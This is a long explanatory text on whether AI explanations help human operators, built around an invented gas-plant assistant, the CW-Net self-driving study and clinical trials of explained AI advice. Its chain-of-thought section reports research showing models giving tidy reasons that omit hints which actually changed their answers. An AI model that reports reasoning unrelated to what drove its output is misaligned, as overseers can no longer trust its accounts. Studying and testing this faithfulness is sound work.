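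| Concepts built into the decision | The model has to compute its output from named concepts | Labelled data, and sometimes accuracy | A concept may respond to something other than its name |

### Working back from the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest version replaces one reading at a time with a normal value and runs the model again. If the assistant gives isolating line 4 a score of 0.9, and the score drops to 0.4 with a normal pressure reading, pressure gets a credit of 0.5.

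Replacing one input at a time to measure its effect on the score goes wrong when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the score is 0.9 if either of two gas detectors reads high and 0.3 if neither does, and both currently read high. Replacing either reading leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still high. The method therefore gives each detector a credit of zero, although together they raise the score by 0.6.

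A more thorough method, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Whichever detector comes first raises the score by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. An operator who saw the zeros would think the assistant ignored the detectors, and one who saw the Shapley figures would think it gave them equal weight. Neither operator would learn that one high reading is enough to raise the score, which she needs to know when a detector fails.

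The thorough method also takes far more computing. An assistant with 15 inputs has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations to test, so software usually tries only a sample. And the answer depends on what someone decides is a "normal" reading.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "No isolation if pressure were above 42 bar". People find these easy to follow, but several changes may be equally small, and the software has to pick one. The operator may also mistake the statement for advice. If she opened a supply valve to raise the pressure, the recommendation would disappear, but the valve would feed the leak. Some models can't reliably answer counterfactual questions. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (2025) derives a criterion for whether a model's architecture supports a given counterfactual question.

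The main advantage of both methods is that engineers can add them to a finished system without redesigning it. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) list three drawbacks of after-the-fact methods: they may fail to explain the model properly, which potentially doubles the sources of error; they often disagree with each other; and they can't capture causal relationships among inputs, concepts and outputs. At the plant, for example, a leak makes the pressure fall and the gas readings rise together, but an attribution method scores them separately.

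### The model's own account

A language model can write out its reasons before it answers (a chain of thought) or afterwards. This needs almost no engineering, and an operator can read the result. But unlike MYCIN, which displayed the rules it used, a language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, so it can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the answer.

The computation inside a model is too hard to interpret to compare directly with the model's explanation. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a tester might ask the gas-plant assistant whether line 4 is more likely to be leaking than line 3, and in a separate session whether line 3 is more likely to be leaking than line 4. If the assistant answers yes both times and gives different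 sensible reasons, something other than those reasons is probably producing the answers. The study found that models trained to write a long chain of thought were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

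The best-known test of this kind is in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. They picked out the cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Usually it didn't, so a reader would have seen only a tidy argument for the answer.

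Later research has shown that one such result can't be generalized to all models. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three early reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models that did not reason at length. But the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which indicated that the user favoured a particular answer. Other studies the paper reviews suggest that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. A chain of thought can also leave out a key factor without containing anything false, and its usefulness for monitoring varies sharply between model families.

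The result of a test also depends on which text the tester examines. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the gap between the reasoning that open-weight models (those anyone can download) write before answering and the answers they then give. *Lie to Me* cites a study suggesting that this reasoning may be more faithful than the answer. Many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. If a plant tests its assistant's full chain of thought but shows the operator only a two-line reason, the test doesn't cover the text the operator reads.

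METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it fails such tests. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it would struggle to work out how closing line 4 affects three other lines without intermediate steps, so those steps are more likely to matter to the result.

For a structured problem like that one, developers can go further and have the model translate the question into formal steps, which a separate program executes. The displayed steps are then the ones that produced the result, although the translation could still be wrong. *Lie to Me* points out that this method does not work for open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into symbols. The plant could therefore display a faithful pressure calculation without showing operators how the assistant judged that the readings indicate a leak.

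### Concepts built into the decision

Engineers can build a model with a concept bottleneck, which makes it base its decisions on named concepts, instead of explaining the decisions afterwards. At the gas plant, one part of the model would score "leak", "faulty detector" and "maintenance under way", and a later part would compute the recommendation from those scores only.

For the usual kind of concept model, people have to label many examples with both the concepts and the right answers. The model may also become less accurate, because it can't use information that fits none of the concepts. *From Black-box to Causal-box* derives a fundamental trade-off between a model's predictive accuracy and its ability to answer counterfactual questions. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a method that extracts concepts from an existing model and allows at most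 five per prediction. It was more accurate than other concept models at identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary opaque models.

Concept names can also mislead. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists leakage as a common weakness, meaning that a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. The later part of the model receives the scores, not the names. If training made the "leak" score 0.74 for recently serviced lines and 0.71 for others, the recommendation could depend on maintenance while the screen displayed only "Leak".

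A concept model can also learn the wrong relationship between its concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary concept bottlenecks reflect statistical correlations in their data rather than real causes. A model trained on the plant's records might recommend isolating line 4 because of "recent maintenance" and accurately display that reason. An experienced operator would at least see that it was a poor reason to close a line.

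### The concept-wrapper network

Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have used this idea in a real car with their concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The technical details and figures below come from the preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

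CW-Net modifies the planner, the software that decides where the car should go next. The original planner learned from 80 hours of human driving. It generates a set of candidate paths and encodes each one, along with a description of the scene, as a list of numbers. A final layer then turns each list into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do, and the car takes the highest-scoring path.

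The researchers replaced that final layer with two others. The first, the concept layer, converts the numbers into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, the scoring layer, computes each path's score from those probabilities alone. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged, trained the concept layer on labelled scenes, and trained the scoring layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. The dashboard displays the concept probabilities while the car drives.

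In simulation, the modified planner's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure, so the main drawback of the modification was the amount of data it required. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training set contained 130 million scenes with concept labels.

Kenny and colleagues describe the explanations as "causally faithful" because the scores depend only on the concepts. This is a stronger guarantee than after-the-fact methods provide, but it covers only the steps from the concept layer onward. CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why it resembles them.

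CW-Net's concept detections were also often wrong. In the preprint's tests on new scenes, it detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but roughly three in four of its detections were false (23% precision). A dashboard reading of "close to cyclist" was therefore weak evidence that a cyclist was nearby. Leakage is possible here too, because the scoring layer learned to reproduce the old planner's choices and could have used any extra information in the probabilities.

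### The cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested the car on a closed course and a private lot with an experienced safety driver. At one spot it kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But shortly before each stop, the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept probability.

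That ruled out the cone but did not prove that the planner was responding to a phantom vehicle. The design of the network and the concept's link with braking elsewhere both support that explanation. A more direct check would be to hold the concept's probability near zero in software and see whether the planner's output was still to stop.

In another test, the car stopped just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle". When he moved the car farther from some parked cars, the probability fell and the car began to drive. This is weaker evidence than the cone test because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The team also used a variant of the network for this test.

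The cyclist test matters most for safety. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, which would have reassured anyone watching, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this during the tests and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit him. A separate rule-based system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

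A low probability could have meant merely that the concept layer had missed the cyclist, so the display gave the driver a reason for caution but not a diagnosis. It also explained only the planner, not the whole car. An explanation can be faithful to one component but leave out the one that determined what the machine did, so a requirement should state which parts of the system the explanation must cover. At the gas plant, these would include the separate safety system.

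### What the human studies measured

The team re-created the three situations online for 120 people to test whether such explanations change beliefs. One group saw the CW-Net explanation and the other saw a generic one. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 with the generic explanation, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

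In all three situations, though, the CW-Net explanation pointed away from the driver's mistake. Someone who believed whatever the screen displayed would have done well, so the study couldn't show whether people notice when an explanation is misleading. They would often need to, given a precision of 23%. Concept-based explanations are supposed to help people find flaws in a model, and *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) asks whether they help people recognise that an AI system cannot make a distinction it should.

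The *Nature* version came closer to testing an operator's task, which is to predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported better predictions with CW-Net, including during surprising events in the larger study. The public-road recordings in that study came from drives with a person at the wheel, so they are a less direct test of a car driving itself.

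No study has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner and a limited set of scenarios. They also found that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, adds that the team used an older experimental planner with notable gaps, so the explanations had more to reveal. An operator of a better planner would see fewer surprises and might look at the dashboard less.

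### Changing the factor that the explanation names

The team that removed the traffic cone was using the most basic test of an explanation, which is to change the factor it mentions and see whether the system's behaviour changes. As a control, testers also need to change something the explanation does not mention.

At the gas plant, the team might take 50 recorded alarms in which the assistant recommended isolating a line and gave falling pressure as the main reason. They replace the pressure readings with normal ones, leave everything else unchanged and run the assistant again. In this invented example, the recommendation changes in 41 of the 50 cases. When they restore the pressure readings and change the date of the last maintenance instead, the recommendation changes in 6.

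The rates are 82% and 12%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 90% and about 6% to 24%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. In these cases, pressure usually affected the recommendation and the maintenance date usually didn't. For the assistant that actually relied on maintenance, the counts would have been reversed, and the team would have caught the false message before the operator learned from it.

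The exceptions matter as much as the totals. In nine cases the assistant still recommended isolation when the pressure reading was replaced with a normal one. The gas readings alone may have been enough, as with the two detectors that each got a credit of zero, or pressure may have played no part. Replacing the pressure and gas readings together would help to tell which. In the other run, six recommendations changed when the maintenance date did, which suggests that the message left out something important in those cases. But a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so the team should also run all 50 cases again with nothing changed. If five recommendations change in that run, the six changes are very weak evidence that the message left anything out.

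Several things remain open even after a good result:

- The team tried only one unnamed factor. An assistant with 15 inputs has many others, and the testers should start with those that could plausibly affect the recommendation. Changes to named and unnamed factors should also be of similar size compared with their normal variation.
- Normal pressure beside two high gas detectors may be a combination the model never met in training, so its response may reveal little about ordinary alarms. A simulator can change related readings together, but then it is harder to tell which of them mattered.
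- The test doesn't reveal the route from factor to action. If someone had removed the cyclist, the car would presumably have driven on, which would seem to confirm that the planner had responded to the cyclist. Only a test with the backup system switched off, in simulation, would have exposed the mistake.
- The counts do not show that isolating the line was right, or that a faithful reason keeps an operator from accepting wrong advice.

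Testers can also use the hint experiment to look for omissions. They could add a note to the shift log, such as "Supervisor suspects line 4", and replay alarms in which the readings don't clearly point to any line. If the recommendation shifts to line 4 and the message mentions only pressure, the explanation omits something that influenced the recommendation. This test is particularly useful for an assistant built on a language model, because anything in the text it receives might affect its answer.

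All of this requires someone to replay recorded alarms with edited inputs. A buyer who doesn't secure that access in the contract may have to rely on the supplier's assurance. A requirement for the plant could read:

> For each main reason the assistant can display, the team shall replay 50 recorded cases three times, once with the reading named in the reason changed, once with a plausible unnamed reading changed, and once with nothing changed. The recommendation shall change in at least 80% of cases when the named reading changes and in at most 15% when the unnamed reading changes. An engineer shall review every exception.

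An assistant whose true rate for the named reading was only 70% would reach the 80% pass mark by luck about 8% of the time. A plant that found this too lax would need to test more cases or raise the pass mark.

### When an exact explanation is unusable

Engineers can sometimes remove all doubt about an explanation's faithfulness by writing the rules that govern a system in formal logic and having software enforce them. The rules are then an exact account of what the system may do, but people may not be able to read them.

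Temporal logic, which describes how events must unfold over time, is a common choice. A rule for the valves on line 4 might be:

> G[0,600] (pressure < 40 → F[0,60] closed)

"G[0,600]" means "at every moment in the next 600 seconds", and "F[0,60]" means "at some moment in the following 60 seconds". So whenever the pressure is below 40 bar, the valves must be closed at some point within a minute.

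This rule allows the valves on a leaking line to reopen after a second, as long as they close again within the next minute, though someone reading it quickly could think it guarantees that the system will shut the line off. Valves that stayed closed all day would also satisfy it, even though no gas would flow. Anyone validating such a rule has to consider both whether the system will stay safe and whether it will get its work done.

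In *STL* (2023), Siu and colleagues asked people, some trained in formal methods and some not, to judge whether a system that obeyed a set of temporal-logic rules would be safe and complete its task. Participants were often wrong, and the experts were overconfident about how easy the rules were to interpret. Siu and colleagues conclude that such specifications are not inherently interpretable to people. They leave open whether better presentation would help, and call for research into design principles.

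The plant should therefore keep the formal rule for the software that enforces it and give operators a plain English sentence that has been checked against the rule. The sentence "The valves will close within a minute and stay closed" is false, although it is much easier to understand.

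## Testing whether operators decide better

An explanation can be readable and faithful to the system without improving operators' decisions. To find out whether it helps, the gas-plant team has to test operators on a simulated plant, show the explanation with some recommendations but not others, and count the good and bad decisions. Medical researchers have run several trials of this kind, and in most of them explanations made less difference than their designers would hope.

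### Setting up the trial

Participants should be the people who will use the system, working under the conditions they will face on the job. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected, so it is hard to know how the AI's feedback would affect them at work. At the gas plant, operators should sit at their usual console with other work to do, and a simulated large leak should give them the same 20 seconds to decide as a real one would.

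A test has to include some wrong recommendations. In a small Japanese trial, physicians had two minutes for each of 16 written cases. One group also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in eight of the cases. Researchers have to decide in advance which recommendations are wrong, and people can disagree about that. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated intensive-care trial in which the researchers first tried their cases on other doctors. Those doctors agreed with the researchers' ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe 93% of the time.

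If half the recommendations in a session are wrong, operators may stop trusting all of them, which they might not do at work. If only one in a hundred is wrong, operators may never see a wrong one. The team can start with a run of correct recommendations and spread the wrong ones over several sessions.

In other trials, the assistant should misunderstand a query. For example, the operator asks whether line 4 is isolated, the assistant answers after checking only the inlet valve, and the team records whether the operator notices. An explanation may help even when nobody doubts the answer, because it can show which question the assistant answered.

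Operators in the trial should handle some alarms with the assistant's recommendation and explanation, some with the recommendation alone, and some with no assistant. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, and comparing the last two shows whether the advice alone helps. Every alarm should appear equally often in each condition, so that no condition gets more of the easy ones.

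The test could easily include a further condition in which the assistant displays a sentence as long as the real explanation but with no information about the case, such as "This recommendation is based on a full analysis of all available readings." If operators accept advice as often with this sentence as with the real explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.

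### What to measure

To test situation awareness, the team can pause the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask her questions. "Which lines are isolated?" tests what she has perceived, "Why is the pressure falling?" tests what she has understood, and "Will line 2 stay below its limit?" tests how well she can predict what happens next. The pauses interrupt her work, so the team should measure decision times in separate runs.

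Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but can't replace these questions. The plant controller with her "19 hours" would have rated her awareness highly. In *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), real nuclear reactor operators rated their own awareness after each simulation.

To test an operator's mental model of the assistant, the team can show her readings and ask what the assistant will do next, as researchers did with the concept-wrapper network for self-driving cars. The test must include cases where the assistant will fail. For example, if the assistant relies too much on maintenance records, an operator who understands it should predict that it will miss a slow leak on a line nobody has serviced.

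Average decision time can mislead if the team counts only correct decisions. Suppose the explanation leads slow, careful operators to make more mistakes. The average then leaves out more of their slow answers, so the explanation seems to have made people faster. The team should also report the share of operators who had made the right decision by the deadline.

The most important measures are how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Researchers define over-reliance in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts it only when people who were right adopt the AI's wrong answer. Teams did this in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right, and they failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. The rate of failing to take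 correct advice rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer.

This definition leaves out a person who had no opinion and accepted a wrong answer. During an alarm, a gas-plant operator will rarely reach her own conclusion before the assistant's advice appears, so the team should count every wrong recommendation she accepts.

Explanations can also change what people do besides accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when an AI system displayed how much each symptom contributed to its prediction, compared with 30% when they used a standard clinical score. Unlike an extra throat swab, which is a minor burden, an extra check during a gas leak might use up the time the operator has left to act.

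### Why satisfaction and stated trust are not enough

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them, so a survey of their opinions isn't enough to show whether it improves their decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model, highly for understandability and trust. It also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

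Trust ratings have a further problem, which is that the score also rises when operators come to trust a faulty assistant more.

Ratings sometimes match performance, and they can reveal wording that operators find unclear or irritating. The team should collect ratings to find such wording, but a supplier's requirement should not use "operators are satisfied with the explanation" as its pass mark.

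### When the total improves and judgement does not

In this invented trial, operators at the gas plant receive 100 recommendations without an explanation and 100 with one. In each set, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An operator decides correctly when she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
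| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 5 = 81 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 |

With the explanation, operators accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. A supplier could still truthfully report that the explanation increased correct decisions from 80 to 81.

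Psychologists use d′ ("d prime") to measure how well a person can tell two things apart, separately from her general willingness to say yes. The method assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts it if the impression is above some cutoff. It also assumes that her impressions of right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread, with right recommendations making a better impression on average. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero if she can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

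To calculate it, the team converts each acceptance rate into the number of standard deviations between the cutoff and the centre of the curve, using a standard table, and subtracts one from the other:

- Without the explanation, 90% becomes 1.28 and 60% becomes 0.25, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.
- With the explanation, 95% becomes 1.64 and 75% becomes 0.67, so d′ = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97.

The explanation made the operators slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong and more willing to accept advice, shifting their cutoff by about 0.39 standard deviations.

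The explanation kept operators from rejecting correct advice in four cases but led them to accept wrong advice in three. It therefore did more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than a third worse than rejecting correct advice.

The total also depends on how many wrong recommendations the trial includes. With the same acceptance rates but only 5 wrong recommendations in 100, correct decisions would rise from 87.5 to 91.5 on average. With 25 wrong ones, the total would not change, and with 50 it would fall from 65 to 60. A supplier who tests mainly good advice can therefore make almost any persuasive explanation look useful, so an assessor should ask for separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

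Twenty wrong recommendations are too few to show whether operators' decisions changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in wrong acceptances runs from about 14 percentage points lower to 44 points higher, and a drop of 0.06 in d′ could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in wrong acceptances from 60% to 75%, the team would need roughly 150 wrong recommendations in each condition, or about eight for each of 20 operators. It may need more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

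### Intensive-care prescribing

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors on cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour.

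The trial had four conditions, and every doctor went through all of them with different patients. In the first, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the second, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients. In the third, they saw the dose recommended by an AI system called the AI Clinician. In the fourth, they saw the recommended dose with an explanation.

Compared with the first condition, the recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition.

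After the trial, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than the others. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using such ratings to judge explanations for clinical experts.

Doctors don't agree on the right dose for a patient with sepsis, so the trial measured influence rather than correctness. It can't show whether the 90-millilitre shift would have helped or harmed patients.

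The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The screen listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group, which helps to explain why the patient was in that group but not why the group should get that dose. A doctor who doubted the dose had nothing to check it against. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

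Researchers have since made the task more realistic. In the eye-tracking trial, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulation suite while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for a prescription. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also used a physical simulation with safe and unsafe advice, and doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctors whose first dose was far from the average weren't significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't protect patients by supervising only those doctors.

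### Biased models and chest X-rays

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first two cases had no AI help and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

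Some of the predictions came from models that the team had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. That model's heatmap highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

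| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that these explanations highlighted areas completely unrelated to the illness, because the team thought it was obvious.

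But a heatmap shows only where a model found its evidence, not how it used that evidence. To spot the bias, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the bones, guess that the model was estimating the patient's age, and conclude that it was using age in place of signs of disease. The message "Pneumonia likely because the patient is over 80" would have made all three steps unnecessary, but the trial did not test it. The trial was also an online survey, so participants may have looked less carefully than they would at a real patient's X-ray.

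### How far wrong advice can lead experts

Wrong advice can mislead specialists even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

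| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a trial without wrong suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. The figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists, because 30% of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong.

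None of these clinical experiments let participants ask the system questions, so they can't show whether explanations reveal a misunderstood query. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Its trial gave doctors suggestions during a simulated conversation with a patient, which is closer to how an operator would use an assistant.

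### Puzzles, logic questions and a revised conclusion

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared ways of supporting the same kind of decision. In one experiment, people solved Raven-style puzzles, in which they choose which of eight shapes completes a pattern. Each person saw an AI system's answer to ten puzzles, and four of the ten answers were wrong. The answer came in one of four forms:

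- The answer alone.
- The answer with an explanation written by a language model.
- The answer with a heatmap of the puzzle.
- The answer with the probability that the model gave to each of the eight options.

The researchers measured error recovery, meaning how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. This is harder than noticing a mistake, because someone who rejects the wrong shape may pick another wrong one. People recovered from 16.2% of the errors with the written explanation and 37.5% with the probabilities. The probability group had 20 people. If the explanation group did too, people recovered from about 13 of 80 errors with the explanation and 30 of 80 with the probabilities.

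The difference in error recovery was not statistically significant in the revised analysis (p = .055), although it looks large. If the form of support had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 18. The usual limit is one in 20, so the result neither establishes nor rules out an effect.

Besides receiving different forms of support, the two groups saw different puzzles, answered by different systems. The explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities accompanied answers from DCNet, a program built for such puzzles. The mistakes in one group may therefore have been easier to spot. The gas-plant team can avoid this problem by showing the same wrong recommendation in every condition.

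The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The earlier version described a "persuasion paradox", in which written explanations increase people's confidence and their reliance on the AI without improving the team's decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It also promoted selective automation as the most accurate approach to the puzzles. In this approach, the software accepts the AI's answer when one option is clearly ahead and otherwise leaves the choice to the person.

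The November 2026 version makes weaker claims. It reports that written explanations didn't improve accuracy on the puzzles compared with showing the answer alone, and that no other form of support did so significantly. It also reports that the best support depends on the task. It treats selective automation as a benchmark calculated from the probability group's answers, because no separate group used it. The revised conclusion fits the data better, because a failure to find a benefit is not evidence of harm. An assessor who quotes this paper should check which version the claim comes from.

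In another experiment, written explanations did help. People answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT-5's answers available. Those who saw its explanations were more accurate than those who saw the answer alone, human experts' explanations, or probabilities. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, which required overruling some of its mistakes. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error recovery on these questions, so one set may be a copying error.

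The model was prompted to write a sentence or two about every answer choice, not only the one it chose. A reader could compare the four explanations and check each against the question. The probabilities were of little use because the model usually gave its answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer was right.

### Pooling the experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimated an average effect by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

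Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggested that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into studying how people and machines divide the work.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The gas-plant team should therefore also score the assistant on its own. If it consistently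 diagnoses leaks better than the operators do, a better explanation may not be enough to make their final decisions better than the assistant's.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, though, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

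This doesn't overturn the earlier finding. The analysis compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that those experiments may have differed in many ways. Explanations from generative AI also often contain facts and arguments that people can use directly, whereas many earlier ones only ranked a model's inputs. A gain over people working alone doesn't show how much the explanation added to the advice, or whether people accepted more wrong advice. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

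The new analysis also links a division of labour between people and AI to better results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests one reason. Showing people a model's top two answers helped them on questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. If there is time, one operator at the gas plant could read the detectors and report what they indicate before the assistant displays its recommendation.

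### Whether explanations inform or persuade

Critics argue that explanations persuade people more than they inform them, because people treat the presence of a reason as a sign of competence and don't examine the reason itself. Defenders reply that researchers have mostly tested explanations that nobody could check, and that such tests reveal little about better explanations.

The most direct evidence for the critics is an experiment cited by Nagendran and colleagues. Explanations increased the AI's influence on people's answers, but good explanations increased it no more than poor ones. In another of Cohen's experiments, which revealed the AI's answer and explanation in stages, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that the features of an explanation that people trusted were not the ones that predicted a correct answer.

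The two large clinical trials support only half of the critics' claim, because the explanations failed to inform clinicians but there is no sign that they persuaded them. In the intensive-care trial, recommendations with an explanation shifted doses no further than recommendations alone. In the X-ray trial, the biased models reduced accuracy slightly less among clinicians who saw heatmaps than among those who did not.

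The defenders can point to the same trials. An intensive-care doctor couldn't use the five listed measurements to verify a dose. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) makes a similar point about factories, where standard methods rank inputs in a way that data scientists can interpret but operators can rarely act on. The LSAT result also supports the defenders, because readers could check those explanations against the question. So does *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), in which people without expertise had to work out why a robot had failed to pick something up. They chose the right cause and remedy more often when they were given explanations that described the robot's surroundings than when they were given none. Those explanations were presumably true, though, so the study doesn't show what people would do with false ones.

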